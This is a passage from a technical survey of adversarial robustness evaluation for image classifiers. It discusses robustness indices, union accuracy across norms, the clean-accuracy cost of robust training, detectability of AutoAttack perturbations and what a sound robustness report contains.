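On the real networks, both of the leads above nearly disappear when the index is used. The CIFAR-10 pair scores 59.5 and 60.4, with the three-norm network now slightly ahead, and the ImageNet pair scores 75.0 and 74.1. Other rankings hardly change. The five best CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 are also the five best on the l-infinity index, in a different order.

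Index values can be compared only within the same pool. Adding a third network with a distance of 20 on every image to the example would lower the scores of A and B to 34% and 37.5%, although neither network had changed. Their order would stay the same because every network has the same denominator. The choice of attacks can change the order, since an attack pool that works poorly on one network overstates that network's distances. Scionis and colleagues publish a fixed pool to keep scores comparable. Six of their eight rankings were identical at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image.

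The area can also mislead because it includes radii at which the altered images may no longer show their original class. Network B leads because of images that withstand perturbations of 12/255 to 18/255. If we cap every distance at 8/255, the averages become 6.1 for A and 4.8 for B, so A leads. An evaluator could stop the area at the largest radius where people have checked that the images still show their original class, but that still requires choosing a radius.

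The curves can also show early that a new network is less robust than an old one. More queries can lower the new network's curve but never raise it, so if its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below the old network's 12,000-query curve, the remaining 8,000 queries are unnecessary.

### Several norms at once

An index for one norm says little about the others. Scionis and colleagues tested two ResNet-18 networks from the same research group, one trained against l-infinity attacks and one against l2 attacks. These are their index values:

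| Trained against | l0 | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 23.5 | 24.2 | 56.4 | 70.7 |
| l2 | 50.1 | 64.1 | 82.0 | 54.5 |

The l2 network loses 16 points in l-infinity and gains 26 to 40 points in each of the other norms. The network that ranks first of 20 in l-infinity ranks 13th in l0, 14th in l1 and 16th in l2.

Even for linear classifiers, the ranking can depend on the norm. The minimum distance from an input to a linear classifier's decision boundary is the absolute value of its score divided by a norm of the classifier's weights, and the perturbation norm determines which weight norm applies. Changing the perturbation norm therefore multiplies every radius on the classifier's accuracy curve by the same factor. This factor differs between classifiers, so two curves that cross in one norm may not cross in another.

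To measure robustness in several norms together, researchers use union accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly throughout all the balls:

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : F(x') = y_i \ \text{ for every } x' \in B^{1}_{\varepsilon_1}(x_i) \cup B^{2}_{\varepsilon_2}(x_i) \cup B^{\infty}_{\varepsilon_\infty}(x_i)\,\}$$

As *S2O* (2026) points out, it can't exceed the lowest of the separate accuracies. Scionis and colleagues list separate accuracies at the customary CIFAR-10 radii, which put these ceilings on it:

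| Network trained against | l1, 12 | l2, 0.5 | l-infinity, 8/255 | Union at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity (Cui and colleagues) | 9.5% | 70.1% | 67.9% | 9.5% |
| l2 (Rade and colleagues) | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% | 43.6% |
| l1 (Jiang and colleagues) | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| all three (Maini and colleagues) | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% | 36.0% |

The first network is among the best in the pool on the usual benchmark, but its robust accuracy falls by at least 58 points when the evaluation also includes l1 attacks. The l2 network has the highest upper bound on robust accuracy, above that of the network trained on all three norms, though the networks differ in more than their training norm.

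Union accuracy can be well below the lowest single-norm accuracy if different attacks break different images. For the network trained on all three norms, it could be anywhere from 0% to 36% given the separate figures, so an evaluator has to check whether each image withstands every attack. Union accuracy is low even for recent methods. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which routes each image to a mix of specialised subnetworks, reaches 18.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.86% and 15.21% for two earlier methods. Its l1 accuracy there is 28.40%. On ImageNet-100, a smaller version of ImageNet, it reaches 39.65%, with 73.58% clean accuracy.

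Radii need as much care when a benchmark combines several norms as when it uses one. *S2O* reports union accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two sets, both with an l1 radius of 12. One adds l2 at 0.5 and l-infinity at 2/255, and the other adds l2 at 1.5 and l-infinity at 8/255. The milder set effectively tests only l1 and l2. A change of 2/255 in all 3,072 values has an l2 size of only 0.43, so the l2 ball already contains every image in the l-infinity ball.

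*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tests 16 CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Besides l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks, the types include shifted colours, shifted pixels, elastic distortion, two attacks through JPEG compression, and one limited by LPIPS distance. Because attacks differ in difficulty, the benchmark scores a network on each one by dividing its accuracy by that of a ResNet-18 trained against exactly that attack, expressed as a percentage. If the ResNet-18 gets 60% and the network 30%, the score is 50. One leaderboard ranks networks by their average score over all 180 attacks, and the other by their lowest score.

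The best average score is 67.76, from a network trained on all three lp norms with extra data. A network trained only in l2, with a million generated images, comes close at 65.44. The best worst-case score is 3.30. Because the specialist's accuracy can't exceed 100%, some attack leaves the network with that score at most 3.3% accurate, below the 10% expected from guessing. The worst case depends heavily on which attacks and strengths are included, and it would be a harsh measure if any of the strongest settings changed what the picture shows.

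Dai and colleagues found that elastic distortion and shifted pixels were generally the hardest attacks to withstand. Larger networks, which are usually more robust to attacks in a single norm, were no more robust across attack types and often less so. Because evaluation was slow, the benchmark covers only CIFAR-10, and its 16 networks date from 2023 or earlier.

### The price in clean accuracy

A robust network usually makes more mistakes on unaltered images than an ordinary one, but papers rarely report how many more. Bunzel compared all 186 robust networks on RobustBench with several ordinary networks. The table gives the average drop in accuracy in percentage points.

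| Track | Against the best published network | Against the median published network | Against the same or a similar architecture | Against exactly the same architecture (networks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10) |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30) |

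The architecture-matched gaps of 3.5 to 17.5 points best estimate how much accuracy is lost to robust training, since the best published networks also differ in design and training data. But 94 of the 184 matches use a different architecture as a stand-in, because nobody had published the exact architecture's accuracy under ordinary training. The l2 leader on CIFAR-10, a 70-layer network, appears to beat ordinary training by 0.17 points, but its stand-in has 40 layers and half the width.

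Bunzel's CIFAR-100 figure looks wrong. It puts the leading model 20.21 points below its stand-in, which implies that the stand-in's ordinary accuracy is 95.34%. That is exactly the stand-in's accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a comparable network in the same table gets 80.75% on CIFAR-100. Against 80.75%, the leading model's loss would be about six points. The 17.5-point average probably includes more errors of this kind, so the exact-match figure of 14.0 points is safer, though it covers only ten networks.

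The clean accuracy that a robust network appears to lose can depend more on the choice of reference network than on anything else. The CIFAR-10 leader's clean accuracy of 93.60% is 5.9 points below that of the best published network but only 1.2 points below that of the ordinary network on RobustBench, which gets 94.78%. Bunzel uses 96.0% for the same architecture as that ordinary network, so the reference also depends on who trained it. Many robust networks learned from extra or generated images and their references mostly did not, which makes the accuracy lost to robustness look smaller than it is.

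The averages also include many old networks. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks in l-infinity are on average 5.9 points behind the best published network, half the average gap for the whole track.

### Is the benchmark a guide to practice?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues argued in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) that a high rank on RobustBench is weak evidence of practical robustness. They objected that AutoAttack's perturbations at 8/255 are so strong that a simple program can detect them, and that results on tiny images don't carry over to larger ones.

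Their detector splits an image into its spatial frequencies with a Fourier transform and passes the strength of each frequency to a random forest classifier. They measured the share of images on which an attack fools an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 and gets past the detector. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, listed for comparison, look for the smallest change that fools the network. The ImageNet columns use images shrunk to 32, 64 and 128 pixels.

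| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 32 | ImageNet, 64 | ImageNet, 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 0.0% | 11.0% | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| AutoAttack, 4/255 | 0.3% | 27.3% | 19.3% | 17.0% |
| AutoAttack, 2/255 | 9.8% | 45.7% | 40.0% | 41.0% |
| AutoAttack, 1/255 | 14.9% | 48.8% | 54.6% | 47.3% |
| DeepFool | 53.3% | 53.0% | 48.3% | 51.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 42.7% | 48.3% | 46.0% | 41.3% |

The top row supports both objections. Detection gets much worse in the lower rows. A coin toss would miss about half of the altered images, and this detector does little better on ImageNet at 2/255. The advantage of larger images also disappears at 1/255 and 2/255.

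The detector also rejects some clean images. Lorenz and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines missed attacks with false alarms. Their miss rates are consistent with tests on 300 altered images. If they also used 300 clean images, the F1 score at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 implies 23 false alarms. Rejecting one clean image in 13 lowers clean accuracy about as much as adversarial training does. For ImageNet at 128 pixels, the same calculation gives 99 false alarms out of 300, but only about ten for a version of the detector that uses the network's internal responses.

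The attacks differ mostly in the size of their perturbations. An ordinary network fails at tiny perturbations, so an attack that looks for the smallest one, such as DeepFool, leaves almost nothing to detect. Against a network that withstands 8/255 on most images, DeepFool would usually have to make larger changes, and the detector would probably catch many of them. One reason to measure robustness at 8/255 is that it would make a detector more useful.

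The attacks also weren't designed to evade the detector, so the test was not adaptive. Croce and colleagues state that their goal is to measure the listed models' robustness accurately, which doesn't require a stealthy attack. The 2024 revision of *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* adds that human observers detect the changes too, but in the studies described earlier, observers spotted anywhere from a quarter to over four fifths of images at 8/255.

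A ranking on 32-pixel images is weak evidence of how robust a network will be in a product that classifies photographs. Someone choosing a network for such a product would do better to use the ImageNet track or, preferably, test on their own images.

### What a sound report of a robustness score contains

- The dataset, the number and choice of test images, their size in pixels and any resizing or cropping. With 1,000 images, a score near 50% has a margin of about 3 points either way at 95% confidence, and with 10,000 images about 1 point.
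- The norm and the radius, in pixel values between 0 and 1, with the reason for the radius and the result of any check that people still see the original class. If the evaluator removed invalid images, the list of them.
- Clean accuracy beside robust accuracy, and the clean accuracy of an ordinary network with the same architecture and training data, with its source.
- The attack, its version and settings, and any warnings it gave. For a defence that adds anything to the network, an adaptive attack and a description of how it works.
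- A robustness curve, or at least scores at half the radius, the full radius and one and a half times the radius.
- Accuracy in at least one norm that the training did not cover. A claim about several norms needs union accuracy, measured image by image.
- The spread over several training runs, if the claim is about a training method and not about one network.
- Any certified accuracy, at the same norm and radius, labelled as a lower bound.
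- The weights, and for each test image the smallest successful perturbation found, so that others can run a stronger attack and combine the results.
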